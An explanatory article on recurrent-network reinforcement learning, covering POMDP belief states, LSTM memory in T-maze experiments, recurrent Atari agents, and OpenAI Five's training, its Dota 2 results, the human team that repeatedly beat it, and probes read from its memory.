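# Deep reinforcement learning with recurrent networks: what it has achieved and what it means for safety

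## Reinforcement learning, recurrent networks and why they are combined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot body, receives a numerical reward, and changes itself so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that changes is a neural network with many layers. A recurrent network is a neural network that feeds part of its output back in at the next step, which lets earlier inputs influence later outputs. Researchers began combining the two in the early 1990s because most environments do not show the agent everything it needs at the moment it needs it. For example, one frame of a video game shows a ball's position but not its speed, and a robot in an office building may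 not be able to tell from its current view which of several identical junctions it is at.

Agents of this kind have since beaten professional players at complex video games and handled objects with a robot hand. Their memory also makes them harder to predict, because of the basic way they work.

### Reward, value and the policy gradient

Suppose first that the agent observes the complete state of its environment, $s_t$, at every time step $t$. It chooses an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, a single number that the designers' reward function assigns to that action in that state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights.

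The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Its discounted value is 0.86 at fifteen steps away and 0.84 at seventeen, so the agent has a slight incentive to hurry. Discounting is also equivalent to assuming that each step has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of being the last. At ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ gives the agent a horizon of about two seconds. Designers choose $\gamma$ by hand, and it limits how far ahead the agent can learn to take rewards into account.

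The value of a state is the average return from that state onward if the agent keeps following its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

Training then has to find weights that make the expected return from the start, $J(\theta)$, as large as possible. Policy-gradient methods do this by estimating the direction in which to nudge the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

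The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change of weights that would make the chosen action more probable. The formula scales that change by the return that followed and averages over many episodes, so actions followed by high returns become more likely. The estimate is noisy because the return after an action also depends on luck and the agent's other actions. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline, usually a learned estimate of $V$, and reinforce an action only by how much the return exceeded what was expected. The formula doesn't require knowledge of the environment's rules, and it reflects what the designers wanted only through the reward they specified.

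A second family of methods learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning repeatedly moves its estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q$.

### Hidden facts and the belief state

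All of this assumed that the agent observes the state, which it does not do under partial observability. The standard formal model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the reward function, a set of possible observations, and the probability $O(s',a,o)$ of receiving observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but does not observe $s$. If it maps only the latest observation to an action, it must take the same action whenever it receives the same observation, even if the state is different.

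There is an exact remedy. The agent can keep a belief state $b$, a probability for every state it might be in, and revise it after each action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

For each state $s'$, the update takes the probability that the agent was in a given previous state and that the action moved it to $s'$, and adds this up over all previous states. It multiplies the sum by the probability of the new observation in $s'$, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

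A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how an agent's belief about its position changes as it acts. Four cells lie in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts in cell 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, moves east, and does not observe the goal. It can be in cell 2 only if it moved successfully from cell 1, which has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. Cell 4 also has probability 0.30, from starting there and moving into the wall. Cell 1 has probability 0.067, from failed moves. Rescaled to sum to 1, the belief is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. After a second move east, still without observing the goal, it becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent's surroundings have looked the same throughout, but it is now most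 likely in cell 4, so the evidence favours going west.

The belief state holds everything from the past that is useful for choosing actions; no further detail of the history could raise the expected reward. But computing it requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which a learning agent usually lacks, and even with them the exact calculation becomes intractable for environments of any size. A recurrent network offers a way round both problems. Its hidden state $h_t$, the set of numbers that it passes from one step to the next, follows the rule

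$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

and the belief state follows a rule of exactly the same shape, $b_t = \text{Bayes}(b_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$. Both take the old summary, the new observation and the last action, and return a new summary. Probability theory dictates the second rule, and each number in $b_t$ has a fixed meaning. Training shapes the first, keeping whatever helped to earn reward, and nobody assigns the numbers in $h_t$ a meaning at all. The policy then takes the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$.

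*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measures how much information a recurrent network's hidden state carries about the true belief. The researchers trained recurrent Q-learning agents in small environments where they could compute or approximate that belief, then estimated the information in bits. In a maze with 102 non-final states, the maximum is 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5, and no network with less than 5 attained the highest possible return. When the researchers added variables that drifted randomly and did not affect reward, information about those variables fell during training while information about the useful ones rose. The network therefore learns to track something like the belief state, without the parts that are irrelevant to reward. This evidence is correlational. It shows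 that the information is present in the hidden state, but not how the policy uses it. The match also weakened as the researchers made the agent's actions more random, which made its histories less like those its own policy produced.

### Gates, and errors sent back through time

The simplest recurrent network recomputes its entire hidden state at every step, and old information washes out quickly. Long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds memory cells whose contents persist unless something changes them. Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ (the observation and the last action together). The usual modern equations are:

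$$
\begin{aligned}
g^{\text{in}}_t &= \sigma(W_1 x_t + U_1 h_{t-1} + b_1)\\
g^{\text{forget}}_t &= \sigma(W_2 x_t + U_2 h_{t-1} + b_2)\\
g^{\text{out}}_t &= \sigma(W_3 x_t + U_3 h_{t-1} + b_3)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_4 x_t + U_4 h_{t-1} + b_4)\\
c_t &= g^{\text{forget}}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}_t \odot \tilde{c}_t\\
h_t &= g^{\text{out}}_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ hold the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network passes both $c_t$ and $h_t$ to the next step, so together they make up its hidden state in the general sense.

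The main step is the fifth line, which sets the cell's new content $c_t$ to a fraction of its old content plus a fraction of the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$. The input gate sets how much of the candidate enters. The forget gate sets how much of the old content survives, so despite its name, a value near 1 means "keep" and a value near 0 means "erase". The output gate sets how much of the content reaches the rest of the network, where it can affect the choice of action. A cell can thus hold a fact for a long time and pass it on only when some observation opens the output gate. The 1997 design had no forget gate and kept cell contents at full strength. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added the gate in 2000 so that cells could erase their old content.

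Training uses backpropagation through time. One runs the network forward over a sequence, treats every step as one more layer of a very deep network whose layers share the same weights, and sends the error at the end back through the layers. An error at step $T$ reaches step 1 after a long multiplication:

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial h_T}\cdot\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}$$

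If the factors are typically smaller than one, the product shrinks towards zero and almost no error signal reaches the early steps, which is called the vanishing-gradient problem. If they are typically larger than one, the product explodes. For example, a factor of 1.1 over 70 steps multiplies the error by about 790. According to *Recurrent Policy Gradients* (Wierstra, Förster and colleagues, 2009), these problems typically prevent ordinary recurrent networks from relating events more than ten steps apart. Along the direct path through an LSTM cell, the factor at each step is the value of the forget gate, so a gate near 1 preserves both the memory on the way forward and the error signal on the way back.

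To save computation, many practical systems send errors back only a fixed number of time steps. The hidden state can still carry information for longer, but training does not directly adjust the network to store information for that long.

### The T-maze

Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, designed a task to isolate memory from other difficulties. The agent starts at one end of a corridor of length $N$, with a T-junction at the other end. A "road sign" visible only at the start shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction. Each observation consists of three binary digits: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the sign, 101 along the corridor, and 010 at the junction. The agent receives a reward of 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong turn or for standing still.

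At the junction, a memoryless agent receives 010 whatever the sign was. If it turns north with probability $p$, it is right with probability $\frac{1}{2}p + \frac{1}{2}(1-p) = \frac{1}{2}$, so randomising doesn't help. Its average reward for the turn is 1.95, whereas an agent that stores the sign as a single bit receives 4 every time. An LSTM cell could do this by opening its input gate at the start, letting in a positive number for one sign and a negative number for the other, and closing the gate in the corridor. The forget gate would stay near 1, and the observation 010 would open the output gate.

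The longer the corridor, the closer the forget gate must stay to 1. If the cell keeps 0.9 of its content per step, then after 70 steps only $0.9^{70} \approx 0.0006$ of the signal remains. At 0.99 per step, about 0.5 remains, which is enough to tell positive from negative. The error shrinks at the same rate as it travels back from the junction to the start, so a network whose gates begin at 0.9 keeps almost none of the signal and gets almost no gradient for learning to keep more.

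Bakker varied $N$ from 5 to 70 and trained ten agents at each length. The agents with LSTM, which had only three memory cells and twelve ordinary hidden units, succeeded in every run up to 50 steps and gradually less often beyond that. Bakker compared them with an older type of recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time, and with a table-based agent that could switch one external memory bit on and off. Both began to fail at much shorter lengths. The table-based agent had enough memory, since the task requires only one bit, but it had no gradient from which to learn when to switch that bit.

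Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty that ordinary sequence prediction does not have. An untrained agent wanders, so its early histories are long and erratic, which makes the link between sign and reward hard to learn. The agent must learn to walk reliably to the junction before its histories become short and regular enough to make the link easy to learn. Bakker found it crucial to add a second network that directed exploration, so that the agent tried few alternatives in the corridor and many at the junction. The reward is also distant. With Bakker's discount factor of 0.98, a reward of 4 after 70 steps is worth about 0.97 at the start.

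In a harder test, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart without observing any velocities. The test had two modes, and in the second the two push actions swapped their effects. An input indicated the mode for only the first 50 time steps. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both modes, and the other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of steps. The older recurrent network never balanced it beyond the first 50.

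### From the T-maze to Atari

Bakker's agent learned values. Wierstra and colleagues trained an LSTM policy directly, by the policy gradient. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the environment's probabilities and the agent's own action probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the weights. What remains is the policy gradient given earlier, with the state replaced by the history:

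$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^n_t \mid h^n_t)\,G^n_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes. Because $h_t$ depends on every earlier step, computing $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ requires backpropagation through time. A reward at the junction can therefore change the weights that determined what the network stored at the start.

These agents solved the T-maze up to a length of 90, and for corridors longer than 40 they needed less than a tenth of the training. Both groups used LSTM, so at least some of the decline that Bakker saw past 50 steps probably came from the learning rule rather than the memory, although Wierstra and colleagues also used more cells (ten). They guess that a simple policy is easier to learn than the full set of values behind it. On a noisy maze with 89 states, their agent reached the goal in 95% of trials,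 with a median of 58 steps. A later version of Bakker's agent did slightly worse (93.9% and 61 steps), while people did much better, always reaching the goal and taking 29 steps. LSTM with a policy gradient is also the basic method behind OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019.

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) added recurrence to the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. DQN received the last four frames at each step, enough to infer how things move. Hausknecht and Stone gave their version, the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a single frame at each step and replaced one layer with an LSTM of the same size. They trained it on ten-step stretches of play, resetting the hidden state to zero at the start of each stretch. Such stretches would be too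 short to include both the road sign and the junction of a long T-maze.

The DRQN experiments made Atari games partially observable by blanking each frame with probability one half. On this flickering version of Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN −9.9. Pong was an outlier, as DRQN had no systematic advantage across ten flickering games and did much worse on Beam Rider (618 against 1,686). On the ordinary versions of nine games, the two were roughly level except that DRQN was clearly better at Frostbite and clearly worse at Beam Rider. These ordinary games are weak evidence against recurrence, because four frames already show everything they require and memory had little to add.

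Hausknecht and Stone also trained agents on the normal games and blanked frames only during testing. Both types of agent lost much of their score, but DRQN kept more of it at every level of flicker. Recurrence added little skill under the training conditions but made agents somewhat more robust when the conditions changed.

### Frames, recurrence or attention

Stacking recent frames is the simplest way to give a policy memory, and it is enough for inferring velocities. It fails as soon as the information the policy needs is older than the oldest frame in the stack. A T-maze with a 70-step corridor needs a stack of 71 observations, and the same stack is too short if the corridor is one step longer.

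Recurrence has no such cut-off, and step 70,000 takes no more computation than step 7. However, training must proceed step by step, and everything the agent retains has to fit into a hidden state of fixed size, which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) names as a main limitation. Less of the recurrent part may need training than one would expect. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) froze recurrent networks with random weights, trained only the layers around them, and still obtained recall over hundreds of steps.

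Attention, the mechanism of the transformer networks behind most language models, keeps a separate entry for every past step and recalculates at each new step how much weight to give each entry. Information doesn't have to survive a long chain of updates, so the road sign is as easy to retrieve after 70 steps as after 5. But the computation grows with the square of the episode's length, from about 2,500 comparisons for 71 steps to about 250,000 for 710. Transformers have also been slower to become dominant in reinforcement learning than in language. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their impact in the field as "more modest", and *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) reports that LSTMs scored best and ran fastest on a set of five Atari games.

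### The same view, a different action

Checking an agent before relying on it takes more work if the agent has memory. A memoryless policy for the T-maze is a table with four rows, one for each possible observation, and a person can read all of it. With memory, the action depends on the sequence of observations so far, and four possible observations over ten steps allow more than a million sequences. Most of these could never occur in a maze this simple, but richer environments don't rule out most sequences in this way.

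Anyone who has the network's weights and a complete log of its inputs and actions can recompute every number in the hidden state, but interpreting those numbers is harder. Lambrechts and colleagues had to train a separate neural network to estimate how much information the hidden state contained about the belief. They also needed the belief itself, exact or approximated, for comparison. That requires knowing the environment's rules, so the same comparison can't be made for an agent in an unfamiliar setting.

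Bakker's pole-balancer illustrates this. An inspector who starts watching a minute into an episode might see the pole lean to one side and the agent respond with action 1. In another episode, the pole might lean the same way, with every current input identical, and the agent respond with action 2. Both responses are correct because the right action depends on a signal that was shown only during the first second of each episode. A test that starts from an empty memory and lasts less than a second wouldn't help either, because it ends before the agent has to remember anything.

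## OpenAI Five: a recurrent network that learned Dota 2

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game with full-time professional players, using an LSTM policy trained with a policy gradient, the method Wierstra and colleagues had tried on small mazes. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, becoming the first AI system to beat world champions at an esport. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for the long matches, but reported that it mainly needed to train at a larger scale (OpenAI, 2019).

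### The game and the network

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the other side's main building, the Ancient. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along three lanes towards the enemy base and attack any enemies they meet. Players earn gold and experience from fights and use them to make their heroes stronger. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so the game is partially observable.

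Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) describe the final system in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per match, whereas a chess game usually takes about 80 moves. At each decision, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero.

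The network had 159 million weights, 84% of them in a single LSTM with 4,096 units. Earlier layers compressed the observation into a single vector, which went into the LSTM. Later layers used the LSTM's output to compute the action probabilities and an estimate of the value. Five copies of the network, with identical weights, each controlled one hero and kept their own hidden state. Teammates share their view of the map, so the copies received almost the same observations. An extra input identified the hero each copy controlled.

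Some of the agent's memory lay outside the LSTM. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the observation kept the last known data about that hero and the time since it was last seen. The observation also listed every visible unit's health over the previous 16 steps. A network with no hidden state would still have had this history. Berner and colleagues varied many parts of the system in smaller training runs, but none of their published comparisons removes the LSTM, so its contribution to the agent's skill is unknown.

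### Proximal policy optimisation

OpenAI trained the network by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues at the company had published in 2017. Worker machines played matches and sent the data to a central pool of processors in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play. The system then estimated, for each action, how much better things had gone than expected. It started from the one-step surprise

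$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

the reward plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. An action's advantage $A_t$ is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow it:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights fade over about $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ steps. Actions with a positive advantage should become more probable, and actions with a negative advantage less probable.

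What distinguishes PPO is a limit on how far one batch of data can push the policy. The data came from a slightly older policy, and the estimated advantages are reliable only for policies close to it. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

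where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 by the nearest of those two numbers. Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.10 and the action turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing, so the incentive stops there. For an action that turned out badly, the incentive to reduce its probability stops at 0.08. The policy can still change a great deal, over many batches with fresh data.

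Fresh data mattered more than the team had expected. In small-scale tests, learning slowed significantly when the data came from a network about eight versions behind the current one, a delay of only a few minutes. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent the agent from becoming competent.

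### Opponents and rewards

OpenAI Five trained entirely through self-play. The latest policy played against itself in 80% of matches and against an older version in the other 20%. The older opponents guard against what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to beat anything else. The system kept a score for each past version and lowered it whenever the current policy won, so the current policy more often faced versions that still challenged it.

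OpenAI also used domain randomisation. In March 2017 an early agent for one-on-one matches beat scripted bots but "got confused" against people (OpenAI, 2018). It began to beat people after the developers randomised the units' health, speed and starting level during training. For the five-player game they also randomised the heroes and items, as well as the health of Roshan, a powerful monster that early versions had learned never to approach.

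A single reward for winning, after 20,000 decisions, gives an agent little to learn from. The developers therefore wrote a shaped reward, which also gives points for intermediate results that experienced players consider good. A win was worth 5 points, destroying a barracks 6 and destroying an outer tower 2.25. Each unit of gold earned 0.006 points, and dying lost 1 point. Heroes grow stronger as the game goes on, so to keep late rewards from dominating the total, the system multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks at minute 30 was therefore worth $6 \times 0.6^3 \approx 1.3$ points, much less than a win. The system also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other side's loss. A setting called team spirit determined how far heroes shared their rewards. It rose from 0.3 to 1.0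 during training, and at 1.0 every hero received the team's average.

The shaped reward was close to the real objective but not identical. While debugging, a team member found that setting a leftover group of 128 weights to zero made the agent win about 55% of matches against the unmodified version. Berner and colleagues think training had never found this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same. In a separate small experiment, they based the reward only on winning and losing. That agent learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-coded bot consistently, so the shaped reward mainly made training fast enough to be practical.

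### Surgery and Rerun

The network trained for ten months, during which the game's publisher changed the rules and OpenAI kept adding observations and actions. Starting again after each change would have cost too much. OpenAI instead used what it called surgery, a set of methods for altering a trained network without losing its skill. In the simplest case, a layer computes $y = Wx$ and the developers want to add new inputs $x_{\text{new}}$. They give these inputs weights of zero:

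$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The enlarged network behaves exactly as before, and training then moves the zeros wherever the new information helps.

This exact method failed for the LSTM itself, which the team doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 units in August 2018. New units that all start at zero receive identical gradients, so they never become different from one another. Ordinary random weights would disturb the existing memory, because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself. The team settled on small random weights, choosing the largest that caused no noticeable loss of skill.

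When OpenAI first gave the network control of "buyback", which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, the network used it worse than the old hand-written rule had. The network then began adapting its whole strategy to matches in which everyone misused buyback. The developers solved this by introducing new actions in a small share of training matches and slowly raising the share to 100%.

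By the time of its match against the world champions, OpenAI Five had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota, and its training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day, so the total is about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. This counts only the weight updates, which were roughly 30% of the cost of the training run.

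After the project ended, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. In two months and with 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original computation, Rerun reached a win rate above 98% against the final OpenAI Five. The network that had undergone repeated surgery had levelled off at a lower skill than a network trained from scratch could reach. Surgery still saved time overall, since Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

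Rerun also showed that the order of training matters. An item called the Divine Rapier drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. The original agent met it late in training and coped with it. When the researchers made everything available from the start, the agents' skill began to fall as they used the Rapier. In a repeat run without the item, their skill kept rising. The researchers suspect that the Rapier made rewards too erratic for the network to learn reliable values. Two training runs with the same final rules can therefore go quite differently, which makes it harder to predict an agent's behaviour from a description of its environment and reward.

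### A two-second window and a fourteen-minute horizon

Errors travelled back through the LSTM for only 16 steps. Yet the agent learned to take account of rewards many minutes away. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead an agent's rewards count by the horizon

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the discount factor as $\gamma = 1 - 1/6300$, for which $H = 0.133 \times 6300 \approx 840$ seconds, or 14 minutes. Training thus involved several very different spans of time:

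| Span | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through time | 16 | 2.1 seconds |
| Fading of the advantage weights | about 20 | 2.7 seconds |
| One segment of training data | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Final reward horizon | 6,300 | 14 minutes |

To test whether the long horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with various horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizons tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller. Lengthening the horizon from 180 to 840 seconds raises the weight of a reward ten minutes away from about 4% of its full amount to about 49%.

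The value function makes this possible. Suppose a team that wins a certain fight at minute 10 usually destroys an important building at minute 15. At first the network learns only that the seconds before the building falls are valuable, because the reward arrives within the same segment of data. Next it learns that positions half a minute earlier are valuable, because they tend to lead to positions that already have a high estimated value. Over many matches, the high values spread back to the moments just after the fight. From then on, an action that helps win the fight raises the estimated value within seconds, so the surprise $\delta_t$ is positive and PPO reinforces the action without waiting for minute 15.

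With the final discount factor, the rewards inside one 34-second segment carried only about 4% of the total weight in the return ($1 - \gamma^{256} \approx 0.04$). The other 96% came from the network's estimate of later rewards, so the accuracy of that estimate limited the agent's long-term judgement.

This method can credit actions for rewards that come much later, but it doesn't train long-term memory in the same way. As in a T-maze with a very long corridor, no error signal would travel back from minute 15 to train the LSTM to store a fact at minute 10. The LSTM might still retain the fact if the way it learned to store information over short spans also worked over longer ones. Dota seldom requires such long memory, because the current observation includes the surviving buildings and the heroes' levels and gold. The horizon experiment is good evidence that the agent learned to pursue distant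 rewards, but it doesn't show how long the LSTM retained information.

### The world champions and the public

In its first attempt against top professionals, OpenAI Five lost two matches in August 2018 at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the agent kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both. About eight months later, after eight times as much training in total, it beat OG, the team that had won that tournament, 2–0 in matches lasting 38 and 21 minutes. OG had used an unusual line-up to try to exploit the agent's supposed weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) pointed out that one ranking put OG only eleventh in the world at the time, but did not think the result was a fluke, because the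 agent had also beaten three other professional teams in private.

Two wins are weak evidence about whether an agent has weaknesses that a patient opponent could find. OpenAI therefore let anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019, in an event called the Arena. In the competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 matches, and OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 matches that the humans abandoned, some right after the choice of heroes. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 matches, or 99.0%. The humans would probably have lost most of the abandoned matches, so the true win rate should lie between the two figures.

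One team won ten times in a row. The remaining 32 human wins were spread over 28 teams, so at least 24 of those teams won only once. The team with ten wins had a repeatable method, which ONE Esports describes:

- Its players spread out over the lanes and attacked buildings, a tactic called split-pushing, and avoided large fights with the five AI heroes.
- They killed the AI's creeps before these could reach the human base. Buildings in Dota are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the AI heroes could make little progress there.
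- They used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and get away.
- They bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the AI's Ancient was exposed they destroyed it quickly, and the AI heroes did not come back in time to defend it.

Observers had noticed parts of this pattern earlier. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* described the agent's trouble with invisibility in August 2018, and The Wire noted after the defeats at The International that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up. Self-play likely explains the pattern. OpenAI Five preferred large group battles, so its usual opponent, a copy of itself, did too. A team that avoided those battles and attacked from several sides would have been unlike the opponents it faced in training. Because the agent trained only on matches against itself, it didn't learn from losing to humans,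 so the same plan could work ten times.

The Arena results don't show whether OpenAI Five's trouble with invisible heroes came from its memory. Handling these heroes means inferring their positions from past sightings, so a poor memory could explain the trouble. But an agent with an excellent memory would also fail if its training had seldom rewarded it for tracking invisible enemies. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that invisibility could be learned with more training, while the hand-written parts of the system were "a clear weakness that won't change with training".

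In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman also said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on ordinary game bots. That seems partly fair, since most of the more than 3,000 teams that tried never won. But a skilled team could exploit the weakness reliably, and it took at most four days to find. An average win rate across all opponents doesn't reveal this kind of weakness.

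### Restrictions and objections

OpenAI Five played a limited version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier, the unit that carries items to the heroes.

Irpan found the small pool of heroes disappointing, because strategies that work with 17 may not carry over to the full game. Berner and colleagues answer with an experiment in which training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training at full scale with up to 25 heroes, OpenAI Five played the new ones at only about the 95th percentile of human players. OpenAI judged that its play with them was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. The early-training experiment therefore probably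 underestimates how much adding heroes slows training.

Another objection was that the agent received game data directly, including every visible unit's exact health, while a human has to read the screen and click to find some of it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews the debate and cites a Motherboard article that called these advantages "basically cheating". OpenAI replied that people can obtain the same information, that producing screen images for every training match would have required many times more computation, and that the project was about strategy, not vision. The first point answers the charge of hidden information, but the agent still received instantly what a player needs time to look up.

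A related complaint was that the agent reacted too quickly. In June 2018 its average reaction time was 80 milliseconds. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, with a range of 167 to 267, compared with roughly 250 for people in simple laboratory tests. Even so, Dotabuff (2019), a site that analyses Dota matches, attributed the victory over OG mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights. If that is right, the 2–0 win is weaker evidence of long-term strategy than it seems. The horizon experiment is better evidence, because its agents differed in how far ahead they valued rewards but not in how fast they could react.

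*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) raises a more general objection, arguing that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill at a task without any ability to generalise. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice fit this description well. After losing, the OG player N0tail said that with 50 matches against the agent his team would start winning "very very reliably". Nobody tested that, but the success of the team that won ten games makes it plausible. The objection concerns how to interpret the achievement, not how well the agent played, and it gives a reason to expect sudden failures outside the conditions of training.

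### Reading the agent's expectations from its memory

OpenAI Five had no explicit list of plans that a person could inspect, so Berner and colleagues trained probes, small networks that predicted future events from the LSTM's output. One predicted the probability of winning. Others predicted whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building, or how a hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game. Only the win probe affected the agent's learning, and only slightly, because its errors were also used to adjust the main network.

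Raiman and colleagues studied such probes in more detail. The correct output for an event $k$ steps away was $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. A probe should therefore output about 0.61 for an event one minute (450 steps) away, and a number near 0 for one that is far off or unlikely. Most of these events fell outside the short segments of training data, so the researchers used the probe's own prediction at the end of a segment to set the targets for the steps before it, as in training the value function. On 1,000 self-play matches, they found that the hidden state carried information about attacks on buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and that more training let the probes predict further ahead.

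In the first match against OG, the probes indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map when the team was still 55 seconds from completing it. In the second, they indicated an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, but the prediction vanished when an enemy hero arrived to defend it. Another probe predicted the death of a hero who narrowly escaped. At an exhibition in August 2018, the audience chose a deliberately bad set of heroes for the agent. OpenAI (2018) reports that the win probe gave it a 2.9% chance of winning before the start, and the agent lost. It had won the first two matches against the same opponents with heroes that OpenAI chose using this probe. The final version chose its heroes in a similar way, from the probe's predictions for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams.

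Half a minute's notice of an attack would be useful to someone supervising such an agent, and the agent's actions alone often don't give it. But the probe's outputs can be hard to interpret, since 0.6 could mean either a near-certain attack in a minute or a 60% chance of one right now. A probe also covers only the events that someone thought to train it on.

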